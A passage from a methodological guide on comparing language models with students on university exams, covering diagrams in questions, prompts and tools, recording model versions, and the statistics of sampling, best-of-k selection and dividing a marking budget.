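In *SeePhys Pro*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters whether a problem's information is in text or in an image. They prepared 1,000 physics problems, each in four versions with the same answer, moving information step by step from the text into an image. They also gave 200 of the problems to 100 Chinese high-school students.

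| Version of the problem | GPT-5.4 | Claude 4.7 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in text | 67.4% | 74.0% | 71.0% | 54.0% |
| Structure in a diagram, quantities in text | 64.1% | 67.0% | 72.0% | 58.5% |
| Structure and quantities in a diagram | 55.8% | 56.5% | 66.5% | 59.5% |
| Whole problem in one image, text handwritten | 53.0% | 46.5% | 66.5% | 56.0% |

The third version, with printed text and a labelled diagram, is closest to an ordinary exam question. Replacing the diagram with a full description in words raised the models' accuracy by between 4.5 points (Gemini) and 17.5 points (Claude), while the students did slightly better with the diagram. Across the 15 models tested, average accuracy fell most when labels and quantities moved into the picture, because the model then had to work out which mass belonged to which block or which voltage to which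 branch. A description that states this gives the model help that the students didn't have or need. Claude, Gemini and the students answered the 200-problem subset, while GPT-5.4 answered the other 800, so it is safer to compare results down a column than across a row.

A description can also leave out too much. *Multi-Agent Debate and Visual Information Extraction for SeePhys Pro* (2026), by the team that won a competition on these problems, reports that prose captions lose spatial layout and connections that are often decisive in physics. The team therefore converted figures into SVG, another text format for drawings, and added a prose transcription. This is a sensible way to get the best score from a model, but in an exam comparison it would add another stage at which errors or hints could enter the question.

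Some diagrams aren't needed to answer the question. *OmniPhys* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese physics problems, sorts images into three levels: decorative, fully restated in the text, and essential. An annotator assigns the level after reading only the text. Exam researchers could sort diagrams the same way and safely leave out those at the first two levels. For an essential diagram, the fairest comparison with students uses typed text and the original image. Researchers who also want to measure the model's reasoning about the subject separately from its ability to read images can run a second version that describes the diagram in words, and report both marks.

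### How well current models read diagrams

Results on ordinary exam and textbook questions agree with those of SeePhys Pro, but they are weaker evidence because the questions with figures differ from those without. Bralin and Rebello found that o4-mini solved 96% of text-only problems and 79% of problems with images. On the Iranian exams, GPT-5 scored 84% on text questions and 73% on questions with figures, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 83% to 54%. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad ran the models through a website without switching off its search feature. Typed questions are easier to look up than figures, so searching may have widened the gap.

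Newer models have since replaced all of these, and findings about images go out of date quickly. The BAAI FlagEval Team's *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) at first concluded that longer reasoning in text had not notably improved results on visual questions. An update after the release of Gemini 3 Pro that November reported a large improvement on the same questions.

By late 2026 the best models read simple pictures well. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered between 96% and 98% correctly at the first attempt, but visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. More technical images are much harder. *VIALS-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested how well models interpret scientific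 images, using 161 tasks, each run three times. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 64% even though it had tools for inspecting the images and running code. It answered 103 of the tasks correctly on all three runs.

Exam diagrams probably fall between these extremes, and a general benchmark cannot show whether a model will misread a particular one. Researchers can check by asking the model, in a separate conversation, to list the labels, values and connections in each diagram. If it reads a voltage as 5 instead of 8, they will know why its answer was wrong. They should not correct the misreading for the scored attempt, because students who misread a diagram lose marks too.

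### Drawings in answers

Some questions ask the candidate to draw something. In the Tübingen exam, ChatGPT answered two such questions with valid TikZ code, and Bordt and von Luxburg copied the resulting graphs onto the exam sheet by hand. The drawings were mostly wrong. One graph should have had no loops but had many. For another exercise, ChatGPT made strange figures out of keyboard characters. The researchers copied these exactly, and the answer received no points.

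Two UCL questions asked for a sketch. The model gave written drawing instructions, which Walker and colleagues describe as often comprehensible and good enough for a competent person to turn into a correct diagram. They found no evidence that these questions disadvantaged the model. But a person drawing from instructions has to make choices. If the model writes "a curve that rises and then levels off", the person decides how steeply it rises and whether it crosses the asymptote, and the marks may depend on those details. Code avoids this problem because a program renders it the same way every time.

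At Durham, Yeadon and Halliday looked for words in the questions that were associated with high or low marks for GPT-4. "Sketch" had the strongest association with low marks. They attributed this to the model being able to produce only text, but their prompt had also told it not to attempt sketches or include figures. GPT-4 might have drawn badly if allowed to try, as GPT-3.5 did at Tübingen, but the Durham marks can't show whether it would have. Yeadon and Halliday also advised universities to consider setting multipart problems, sketches and questions about graphics because these are hard for models. That advice calls for the same caution, because the models in their experiment often had no access to the earlier parts or the graphics, so some of the difficulty came from the procedure.

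Newer models are much better at producing drawing code that works than at producing the right drawing. *MathVis* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asked models for 512 figures from advanced mathematics, in TikZ or SVG. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 16 configurations tested, passed the technical check with 94.4% of its outputs, but only 31.25% of its first attempts met every requirement. Typical faults included arrows that pointed the wrong way and intersections in the wrong quadrant. These tasks are harder than most exam sketches, and a human marker would give partial credit where the benchmark gave none. Still, the results show that a drawing that compiles may be wrong, so markers should see it unedited.

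### Leaving diagram questions out

Researchers may want to drop questions that involve diagrams because diagrams are awkward to handle. Bralin and Rebello discarded problems that asked for a sketch, because the textbook gave no answers to them, so o4-mini's overall accuracy of about 90% includes no drawing problems.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A paper has 80 marks for questions in text and 20 for questions with diagrams. A model earns 64 of the 80 text marks and 4 of the 20 diagram marks. Without the diagram questions it scores 64/80, or 80%. On the whole paper it scores 68/100, or 68%. Leaving out the diagrams has turned an upper second into a comfortable first. The overstatement is the diagram questions' share of the marks multiplied by the gap between the model's two percentages:

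0.2 × (80 − 20) = 12 points.

Leaving out questions can also reverse a ranking. A student with 56 of the 80 text marks and 16 of the 20 diagram marks has 72% on the whole paper and beats the model, but has only 70% on the text questions, where the model has 80%. Researchers who drop questions must at least recalculate the students' marks on the remaining questions and say that the comparison covers only those questions.

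Keeping a question but withholding its diagram, as at Durham, has the opposite effect, because the model loses marks for information it never received. If researchers can't give the model the diagrams, they can report a range for the full paper. In the invented example, the model earned 64 marks on the text questions, so its total would be between 64, with no marks on the diagram questions, and 84, with full marks on them.

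## Prompts, course materials and tools

Once the questions are ready, researchers have to decide what to send with them and which tools the model may use. Closed-book exam rules settle this for students, who work with a pen and what they remember, but leave much more undecided for a model.

### What "closed-book" means for a model

Exam rules cannot exclude what a model retained from its training, so a workable definition of "closed-book" covers only the materials and tools provided during the exam. A model takes the exam closed-book if it receives the question paper and the rules but has no search engine, notes or files.

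Under this definition, the model still doesn't know which theorems it may quote or how much detail the lecturer expects, which the students learned by attending the module. Researchers can explain these rules without making the exam open-book, for example by telling the model that the paper is for a first-year module and that answers may use only results from that module. Giving it the statements of those results goes further than explaining the rules, because the students had to memorise them.

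### Conditions to fix in advance

Web search should be off if the students sat the exam closed-book, because it would give the model reference material that the students did not have, and possibly a solution to the same question. Chat websites often have search and other tools on by default. The teams at UCL, Durham and EPFL used an API, which lets a program send questions directly to the model and gives researchers more control.

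Code execution lets a model write a short program, run it and use the result. It would probably have corrected many of the wrong final numbers in the UCL answers. Those errors lost few marks there but could lose many on an exam where marks depend on exact values. For programming questions, the model should have the same tools as the students. If they wrote code on paper, the model should write its code without running it.

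Newer models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. The Maryland professors set it to "high" for o3 in 2025 and to the new level "xhigh" for GPT-5.5 in 2026, yet TaxProf Blog reports no noticeable improvement. Because the model and the setting both changed, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra effort. Running GPT-5.5 at both levels would have measured that effect.

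Students get two or three hours to complete an exam. The nearest equivalent for a model is its reasoning effort setting, though this doesn't correspond directly to a time limit. Researchers can also report how long the model took and how much text it generated.

Studies also need to set a limit on answer length. Yeadon and Halliday limited every answer to 6,000 characters, regardless of how many marks the question carried. A tight limit can cut out steps that earn marks, while a generous one can encourage padding. The EPFL staff who marked GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers complained of long responses that listed relevant facts without solving the problem, and compared this to students fishing for marks. Borges and colleagues suspect that their prompts, which asked for extended reasoning, were partly responsible.

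Temperature controls how often a model picks less probable words. Martínez found that changing it made no significant difference to GPT-4's performance on the multiple-choice half of the bar exam, whereas a prompt with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning did. Borges and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 and added two penalties that make a model less likely to reuse words. They chose these values by judging the fluency and quality of sample answers. The penalties could make mathematical answers worse, because a derivation has to repeat the same symbols line after line. Both models did worst in courses with many derivations, and the settings may have contributed.

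### Four sets of instructions

The UCL, Durham, Tübingen and ETH teams each wrote a different prompt. None of them tried a second prompt on the same questions, so the effect of each wording can only be inferred.

At UCL, Walker and colleagues put three sentences before every question, telling the model that it was "a mathematics undergraduate student", that it should respond as if in an exam at a UK university, and that it should "be precise, thorough and concise". The student role probably helped with the style and level of the answers, but it might also lead a model to write a weaker answer than it could. The instructions to be thorough and concise conflict, and a model that favours concision may leave out a line of a proof that carries a mark.

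Yeadon and Halliday's message for the Durham papers began "You are a Physics professor" and asked for working "step by step". Showing working lets a model earn method marks, and it tended to make models from that period more accurate. The role carries some risk because a professor can reasonably skip steps that a student has to justify. The message also contained four instructions labelled "IMPORTANT", all about formatting, figures or length.

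Bordt and von Luxburg asked ChatGPT for "short, precise answers". They chose not to ask for step-by-step reasoning because similar techniques might also help students. But GPT-3.5 did its reasoning in the text it wrote, so the request for short answers may have limited how much it could reason, whereas a student can think at length before writing a short answer.

The ETH prompt gave the model no role. It began "Please try to solve the following problem" and asked for the necessary steps and explanations. Ding and colleagues also told the model how many subquestions there were and, in one case, asked it to consider the hints. One of their follow-up messages asked it to "clearly state your algorithm and analyze it". They class this as a formatting request, but stating and analysing an algorithm is much of what the course's exams test, and a student who left out the analysis would not have received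 a reminder.

### Marks lost to missing context

The model averaged 53.8 in UCL's Integration module, its lowest average across the eight modules. Walker and colleagues read the marked scripts and found that the model had assumed results that mathematics students usually meet in their third year.

An invented example shows why this costs marks. Suppose a first-year paper asks for a proof that every continuous function f on an interval from a to b has an integral. The expected proof cuts the interval into pieces and compares two estimates of the area, one from the highest value of f on each piece and one from the lowest. Continuity on a closed interval guarantees that, for any ε > 0, sufficiently short pieces make the highest and lowest values on each piece differ by less than ε/(b − a). The two estimates then differ by less than

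ε/(b − a) × (b − a) = ε,

so they close in on a single area. A later theorem by Lebesgue states that a bounded function has such an integral exactly when its points of discontinuity are negligible in a precise sense. A continuous function has no such points, so the theorem settles the question in one line. The argument is valid, but it assumes a much stronger result than the one the student has to prove.

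The UCL prompt described the model as an undergraduate but did not name the year or the module. Walker and colleagues did not repeat the exam with that information, so it is unclear how many of the lost marks the model would have recovered. The same omission seems not to have lowered its marks in Real Analysis, where it averaged 81.4. Researchers therefore can't correct for missing context by adding a fixed number of marks to every result. Repeating the question doesn't expose the problem either, because the model may make the same assumption each time. Its simulated marks in Integration were consistently low, with a standard deviation of only 4.4.

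At Maryland, o3 got its lowest grade in Administrative Law. According to TaxProf Blog, its training data did not include *Loper Bright*, the 2024 case in which the US Supreme Court overruled its *Chevron* decision. For decades, *Chevron* had required judges to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In Secured Transactions, the professors failed to give o3 a key part of the exam instructions.

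The missing instructions were a fault in the experiment, so the exam needs to be rerun with the full text. The outdated law was a real gap in the model's knowledge. Someone who relied on o3 without a search tool would have received the same bad advice, so the grade is a fair measure of the model as released, though a poor one of its legal reasoning. Researchers could test that reasoning better by including the new case with the exam paper.

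For a third exam, the professors also gave o3 the lecturer's full class notes, about 70,000 words, and it did slightly worse than without them. They call this a single data point and note that models' performance can decline as the amount of text grows. The difference could also be due to chance. Several runs with and without the notes would have helped to rule that out. For later exams, they planned to supply any relevant new cases, the complete instructions and a syllabus or list of the cases covered. A list of cases is far shorter than the notes and still shows the model what the course includes.

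Ding and colleagues were also selective, withholding the ETH lecture notes except where an exercise explicitly relied on a result from them. In those cases they supplied the result and first asked the model to summarise it, to check that it had understood. On an exercise about locating points in a geometric structure, both models took the same wrong approach and scored well below the students. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models may have been unfamiliar with the course or weak at spatial reasoning. Repeating the exercise with the relevant chapter supplied would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

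### Typical use and best achievable performance

A researcher who wants to know what mark a model earns in ordinary use needs a prompt like the ones people write. Finding the mark it could earn with the best possible help means trying different prompts, notes and tools.

The average mark that a model would earn over many attempts with one simple prompt is a lower bound on the best average that any prompt could achieve. With only a few attempts, luck can push the observed mark above the prompt's true average, and so can human selection among the attempts. Ding and colleagues describe their result as a "realistic lower bound", but they submitted the best of three attempts. A simple prompt also does not give a lower bound on the marks from typical use, because a student who pastes in half the question may do worse than a researcher who pastes in all of it.

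The EPFL study has the best evidence on how much the prompt matters, because Borges and colleagues asked GPT-4 the same questions in eight ways. The table shows GPT-4's percentage scores on the English-language questions. GPT-4 also marked the written answers.

| Prompt | What it involves | Multiple choice | Written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | The question alone, with a short request to answer | 51.8 | 62.4 |
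| One example | A similar question with its answer | 60.4 | 62.5 |
| Experts | The model names three experts, answers as each, and a vote decides | 53.4 | 67.7 |
| Step by step | Reasoning before the answer | 64.4 | 67.4 |
| Step by step with examples | Up to four worked solutions on the same topic | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Discussion | Three imagined experts reason and criticise each other | 63.2 | 61.8 |
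| Self-review | The model checks and revises its first answer | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| Staged reflection | Understand, propose, criticise, confirm | 65.0 | 63.2 |

Prompting models to reason before answering added 12.6 points on multiple-choice questions but only 5 on written ones. Under the plain prompts, models were told to give only the correct option on multiple-choice questions but could show their working on written ones. Reasoning models now show their working without being asked, so they probably gain less from the reasoning prompt.

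The self-review prompt scored highest on written questions but not on multiple choice. The ranking of prompts also depended on the marker. On a sample of written answers from 11 courses, staff gave GPT-4 an average of 68.3% with staged reflection and 63.5% with the step-by-step prompt. When GPT-4 marked the same sample, the averages were 67.7% with staged reflection and 70.9% with the step-by-step prompt. The margins of error are too wide for either ranking to be secure.

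The language of the instructions had a modest effect. GPT-4 scored 65.4% on English multiple-choice questions when the instructions were in English and 61.7% when they were in French. The simplest choice is to write the prompt in the language of the exam.

The most relevant scores for typical use are those from prompts that students would choose. Borges and colleagues judged, from project reports by master's students taking a language-processing course, that students were most likely to use the plain, expert and step-by-step prompts. These master's students probably know more about prompting than most students.

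### Why 85.1% is not an accuracy

In the published paper by Borges and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 55.9% overall with the plain prompt and 65.1% with the step-by-step prompt. The majority vote over all eight prompts scored 65.8%, and the best answer scored 85.1%. Anna Sotnikova, who worked on the study, told the university's news service that the 65% came from "the most basic, no knowledge prompt strategy", but the paper's figure for simply asking the question is about ten points lower.

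In an example from the paper, eight answers to one question receive two grades of "correct" (1), two of "mostly correct" (0.66) and four of "mostly incorrect" (0.33). The average is 0.58, the most common grade gives 0.33, and the best answer gives 1. For a written question, the vote counts grades the answers have already received, so a student could not use it before handing in the work. On a multiple-choice question, a student could find the most common letter without knowing the grades.

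Counting only the best answer rewards variety as well as knowledge. On multiple-choice questions with four options and one correct answer, a program that guessed at random would average 25%. Over eight independent guesses, its chance of being right at least once would be

1 − (3/4)⁸ ≈ 90%.

The same effect appears in the EPFL data, although GPT-4's eight answers were not independent guesses. On 229 multiple-choice questions from one computer science course, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 66.8% to 52.0% on the majority vote. GPT-3.5 scored higher on the best-answer measure, 88.2% to 85.2%, because its answers varied more from prompt to prompt and so more often included the right option at least once.

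The model could also score higher than 85.1%, because Borges and colleagues used published, mostly non-interactive prompts. A student who questioned the model about a doubtful step might get a correct answer that none of the eight prompts produced.

### Tuning and freezing the prompt

Researchers should refine the prompt on past papers from the same modules. They could compare the plain question with a version that names the year, the module and the results that students may quote, and have a lecturer mark several answers to each version. A trial on an earlier Integration paper might well have exposed the third-year results in time to add a sentence about them to the prompt. Unpublished past papers are better, because a model that has memorised the solutions will do well with almost any prompt.

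The team should then freeze the prompt before anyone sends the live paper to the model, saving the exact text with a date, including any system message and the wording of permitted follow-ups. The prompt can have a blank for the module's name, but nobody should reword it after reading an answer. If the team tries eight prompts on the live paper and reports the highest total, the result has the same upward bias as EPFL's best-answer figure. A study of typical use can skip the tuning, but it still needs a frozen prompt.

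### Recording the model

Bordt and von Luxburg identified the model they tested only as ChatGPT's default on the day of the exam. Walker and colleagues at UCL tested chatgpt-4o-latest, a name that OpenAI could reassign to a new version at any time. Willison (2025) reported in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* on 27 March that OpenAI had just done so, advertising better handling of detailed instructions and complex technical problems. Walker and colleagues say only that they ran their test in March 2025, so readers can't tell which version they tested. The difference could affect the findings, because they report that the model often failed to follow clear instructions, such as to rewrite a logical formula without certain symbols.

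OpenAI still uses model labels whose underlying version can change. It updated the version behind chat-latest on 7 October 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) also describe a May update to GPT-5.5 Instant that kept the name and reduced overly long or bullet-heavy responses. A change of style like this can affect how markers respond to an answer.

A dated snapshot avoids this problem, but only while the company offers it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 17 February 2026 as the shutdown date for chatgpt-4o-latest, less than a year after the UCL experiment. The company withdrew o1-preview in July 2025, about two months after the ETH study appeared, and plans to shut down the April 2025 snapshot of o3 on 11 December 2026. It may give users as little as two weeks' notice before withdrawing a preview model. Researchers can keep using a model with downloadable weights indefinitely if they save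 a copy.

For any other model, the responses will eventually be the only evidence of what it could do, so researchers should keep every response in its original form, including those they do not submit. With each response, they should record the time, the snapshot's full name, the prompt, the tools and all the settings.

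## How many responses to sample

A language model samples its words from a probability distribution, so its answers to the same question vary in substance as well as wording. In a proof, one different word near the start can lead to a different argument.

A researcher who collects only one response to a question can miss how much the model's answers vary. One UCL question asked whether the invertible 2×2 matrices with positive determinant and positive trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) form a subgroup. A subgroup must contain the product of any two of its members, and this set does not. Rotation by 60° has trace 1, but doing it twice gives rotation by 120°, which has trace −1. Walker and colleagues report that some of the model's responses "proved" the set was a subgroup, while others correctly said it was not but gave a counterexample that failed.

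A script with one response to each question is one draw from the many scripts the model could have produced. In UCL's Groups and Matrices module, the model's marks averaged 63.6 with a standard deviation of 6.5. If the marks follow a normal distribution, about 95% of its scripts would score between 51 and 77, a range from a lower second to a first.

Researchers can set the temperature to zero, which makes the model take the most probable word every time. Answers from commercial APIs still vary at this setting, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines. Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) cites measurements in which accuracy at temperature zero had a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points. Even if the answers never varied, they would not show how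 reliable the model is at its normal setting. A model that answers a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time at that setting would always be right at zero, and one that does so 40% of the time would always be wrong. In an example from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), this rounding raises a model's average from 67% to 75%. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce variation.

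### Mean, standard deviation and standard error

Suppose five responses to a 25-mark question score 14, 18, 20, 20 and 23. Their mean is 19, which is an estimate of the average the model would reach over unlimited attempts. The standard deviation, s, measures how far single responses typically fall from the mean. For k responses with marks x₁, …, xₖ and mean x̄,

s = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (k − 1)).

Here the squared differences add up to 44, so s = √(44/4) ≈ 3.3. The standard error measures how far the mean itself is likely to be from the model's true average:

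standard error = s/√k = 3.3/√5 ≈ 1.5.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of responses, so halving it takes four times as many. Extra responses make the mean more precise, but s stays about the same because they don't make the model more consistent.

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the mean when there are many responses. Five responses give only a rough estimate of s, so the usual correction (Student's t-distribution) replaces 1.96 with 2.78. This widens the interval in the example from 19 ± 2.9 to 19 ± 4.1.

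Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, criticise the large-sample formulas that Miller recommends. In their simulations of right-or-wrong questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The formula fails when every answer is right, because s is then zero and the interval has no width. Bowyer and colleagues suggest a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. If a model solves a problem in five out of five attempts, this method gives a 95% interval of 54% to 99.6% for its success rate. Five perfect responses to an exam question are similarly weak evidence that the model will always answer it perfectly.

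### The UCL procedure and incomplete responses

At UCL, eight requests for each of the 33 questions produced 264 responses. Walker and colleagues had only 165 of them marked, to limit the markers' workload. They kept the first five complete responses to each question, so nobody's opinion of the answers affected which ones went into the 40 scripts.

The UCL researchers discarded responses that stopped abruptly before reaching a full solution. Discarding them suits UCL's question about unsupervised exams, because a student using a chatbot would notice such a response and ask again. For measuring ability, the treatment of an incomplete response should depend on why it stopped. It counts as a failure if the model rambled until it ran out of space. If the researchers had set the length limit too low, they should raise it and rerun the question.

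Discarding failures raises the average by their share of the responses multiplied by the gap in marks. For example, if 10% of responses are incomplete and would score 6, while the rest average 18, the true average is 16.8 and discarding adds

0.1 × (18 − 6) = 1.2 marks.

Walker and colleagues say incomplete responses were rare, so the effect at UCL was probably small. It could be larger on questions that need long answers, since those answers are most likely to hit a limit. Researchers should report how many responses they discarded for each question and, if markers have time, have the discarded responses marked too.

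### Composite scripts

The model answered each question in a fresh conversation, so researchers can combine any response to one question with any response to another. Five responses per question give 5⁴ = 625 composite scripts for a four-question paper, and 5³³, or about 10²³, possible sets of scripts across all eight UCL papers.

These 625 composites add no information about the model beyond the 20 marks they reuse. One lucky answer raises the totals of all 125 composites that include it. A researcher who treated the composites as independent scripts would calculate a standard error of s/√625, about 11 times smaller than the correct s/√5. In UCL's Applied Mathematics module, where s was 3.4, that would give 0.14 instead of 1.5.

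The question-level marks behind the composites give a better estimate of the spread than the totals of the five physical scripts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends estimating the variance (the square of the standard deviation) separately for each question and adding the results. With four questions per script, this uses 20 marks instead of five totals. If the questions vary equally and the marks are normally distributed, the resulting estimate has a quarter of the variance of one based on the totals.

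Composites describe a model that answers one question at a time. If it answered a whole exam in one conversation, an early misunderstanding could affect several answers, and totals might vary more. Students who do well on one question tend to do well on others, which is one reason their totals are more spread out than the model's.

### Why resampling understates the variance

Taking every combination also makes the spread look slightly too small. Let the model's marks on one question have true mean μ and variance σ². The 625 composites use each of the five marks equally often, so the variance of that question's marks across the composites is

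(1/5) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

This measures distances from x̄, the average of the five observed marks, which is always at least as close to them overall as μ is. The exact relationship is

Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − 5(x̄ − μ)².

On average, the first sum on the right is 5σ². The mean of five independent marks has variance σ²/5, so the last term averages 5 × σ²/5 = σ². The difference is 4σ², and dividing by five gives (4/5)σ².

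The same factor of 4/5 applies to the whole exam paper, because the composites pair every mark on one question with every mark on the others, and the variances add. Multiplying the composite variance by 5/4 removes the bias. The standard deviation needs a smaller correction, since it is only about 11% too low (√(4/5) ≈ 0.89). With k responses per question the factor is (k − 1)/k, so using two responses would underestimate the variance by half.

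Walker and colleagues point out this bias. They drew their histograms from the resampled marks but laid an unbiased normal curve over each one, and the difference was barely visible. The standard deviations in their table are unbiased.

### The precision of UCL's overall average

The model's average over the eight UCL modules was 71.1. Walker and colleagues do not give a standard error for it, but readers can calculate one from the module standard deviations in their table: 3.4, 3.5, 6.5, 4.4, 3.6, 3.1, 4.9 and 4.4. The squares add up to 151.4. An average of eight independent marks has a standard deviation of

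√151.4 / 8 ≈ 1.54,

which matches the published 1.53 apart from rounding. This is the spread for one complete set of eight scripts. For the mean of five sets, the standard error is 1.54/√5 ≈ 0.69.

A 95% interval therefore runs from about 69.7 to 72.5. It includes marks just below 70, so sampling alone leaves some doubt about whether the model's true average on these papers was first-class. The interval doesn't account for marker error or any effect of the prompt, which was the same for every response.

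### Best of three

At ETH, Ding and colleagues queried each model three times on every exercise and submitted the best response. The person who generated the responses was on the teaching team but did no grading, so the grading stayed blind. Submitting the best of three responses still raised the models' marks.

If marks are normally distributed, the best of three responses is on average 3/(2√π) ≈ 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. On a paper of four questions, each with a standard deviation of 4, someone who always recognised the best response would gain

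4 × 0.85 × 4 ≈ 13.5 marks.

Choosing the best answer to each question separately raises the score much more than choosing the best complete script. A script's total has a standard deviation of √(4 × 4²) = 8, so the best of three scripts would gain only about 6.8 marks. The gain also grows with the number of attempts.

| Responses per question | Average gain per question, in standard deviations | Gain on the four-question paper |
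|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 9.0 marks |
| 3 | 0.85 | 13.5 marks |
| 5 | 1.16 | 18.6 marks |
| 8 | 1.42 | 22.8 marks |

These gains are calculated for a chooser that always picks the best response, without allowing for the limit of full marks. If the chooser's judgement correlates at 0.5 with the eventual marks, the gain is about half as large. UCL's responses also varied less than those in the example. In Groups and Matrices, the most variable module, always choosing the best of three responses would have added at most about 11 marks to the average of 63.6, which would still have turned an upper second into a first.

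The ETH paper does not report marks for the rejected responses, so the gain from selection is unknown. GPT-4o fell four points short of the pass mark on both exams despite the selection, which makes its failure more convincing. o1-preview passed the first exam by 12 points, and selection could account for a good part of that margin. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the variance may be high in such a small set of exercises, but they submitted only one response per exercise, so it cannot be measured.

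Messing notes that developers have also used best-of-k selection to rank higher on public leaderboards. Researchers who want to know what a careful user could achieve can have every response marked and report the mean and best scores separately.

### Variation between questions

More responses show more precisely how a model does on a particular paper. They cannot show how it would have done if the lecturer had set different questions. Miller separates the two sources of uncertainty. For n independent questions with k responses each, the variance of the average mark per question is

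(V_between + V_within/k) / n.

V_between is the variance of the model's true average score from one question to another, and V_within is the typical variance between responses to the same question. Raising k, the number of responses per question, shrinks only the V_within term. In Miller's example of right-or-wrong questions with evenly spread difficulty, V_between is 1/12 and V_within is 1/6. Two responses per question reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but sampling more can't reduce it by more than two thirds.

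The relevant variance depends on the claim. *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

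In UCL's marks, the model's eight module averages ranged from 53.8 to 86.2, with a standard deviation of 10.9. If the modules were a random sample of similar first-year mathematics modules, the standard error of the overall average would be 10.9/√8 ≈ 3.8, more than five times the 0.69 for these particular papers. Sampling unlimited responses would lower it only from 3.84 to 3.78. With just eight modules, the 95% interval would run from about 62 to 80.

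This is a rough guide, because a department chooses its core modules to cover different topics rather than drawing them at random. New papers for the same eight modules would probably change the average less, since the model's strengths in some topics would carry over.

The parts of an exam question also overlap in what they test. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of such overlap on a set of school mathematics problems built from templates. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. The standard correction multiplies the variance by

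1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of problems from each source and ρ is the correlation between results on problems from the same source. If a paper has 20 parts in four questions and ρ is 0.5, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the parts provide about as much information as seven unrelated ones. The correlation varies widely. Qiu found it was about 0.74 for the templates but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project.

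Researchers disagree about how useful repeated responses are, largely because they are measuring different things. Messing compared ways to spend a fixed number of queries on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as first adding more questions and then varying the prompt. Wang found that averaging repeated answers greatly sharpens comparisons between two models on the same questions. A hard question tends to lower both models' marks, so much of the variation between questions cancels out and the variation between responses matters more. An exam study therefore has more reason to collect extra responses when it ranks two models than when it estimates a single model's general level.

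Even then, a few exam papers can't distinguish models with similar scores. Assuming, among other things, no variation between responses, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference 80% of the time would take about 969 independent questions, whereas UCL had 33.

### Dividing the marking budget

The table assumes that a department can mark 24 extra scripts and that scores vary about as much as they did at UCL, with a standard deviation of 4.3 between scripts for the same paper and 10.7 between the model's true averages on different papers.

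| Papers | Scripts per paper | Standard error for these papers | Standard error for similar papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.9 | 6.2 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

All three plans measure the average on the chosen papers equally well, but spreading the scripts over more papers gives a much better estimate of the model's general level. With only one script per paper, however, nobody can tell how much the model's answers vary. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, prove that one run per task can give exactly the right score and still leave a wide confidence interval. They propose covering every task once and repeating a random subset. With 880 coding tasks and 1,100 runs, they repeated 220 tasks. This gave narrower intervals than choosing runs at random did in 15 of 16 model configurations, and the median reduction was 30.6%.

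Some questions need more repeats than others. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) recommends Neyman allocation, a method from survey statistics that gives each question responses in proportion to its standard deviation. If four questions have standard deviations of 1, 1, 2 and 4 marks, a budget of 24 responses is divided into 3, 3, 6 and 12. The standard error of the exam total is then 1.6 marks, compared with 1.9 for six responses each. The standard deviations have to be estimated from a pilot, and a small pilot can estimate them badly. If a question's two pilot responses happen to get the same mark, its estimated standard deviation is zero and the formula gives it no further responses.

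*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) goes further by deciding during the evaluation which questions need more runs. In an illustrative test with 200 items and ten planned runs of each, this method removed between 57% and 97% of the runs without changing the overall conclusions. It works well when a computer does the marking. But exam staff mark complete scripts over a few weeks, and a script that answers only question 4 would look suspicious, so it is usually more practical to collect the same number of responses to every question.

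A department with a fixed number of scripts can divide them as follows:

1. Produce one script for every suitable paper that has a student cohort before repeating any paper.
2. Add a second script for each paper, or for a random selection if there are too few. Two scripts for each of UCL's eight papers would give 33 pairs of marks, enough for a reasonable estimate of the overall spread.
3. If the aim is to estimate the model's general level and more papers are available, spend the remaining scripts on those.
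4. If the aim is a precise mark on particular papers, add scripts until the standard error is small enough. The number needed is (s/target)². For a standard error of 2 marks, a module with s = 4.4 needs five scripts, and one with s = 6.5 needs 11.
5. Generate a few spare responses to each question, and use them in order only to replace ones that are incomplete under a rule fixed beforehand.

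## Having the answers marked blind

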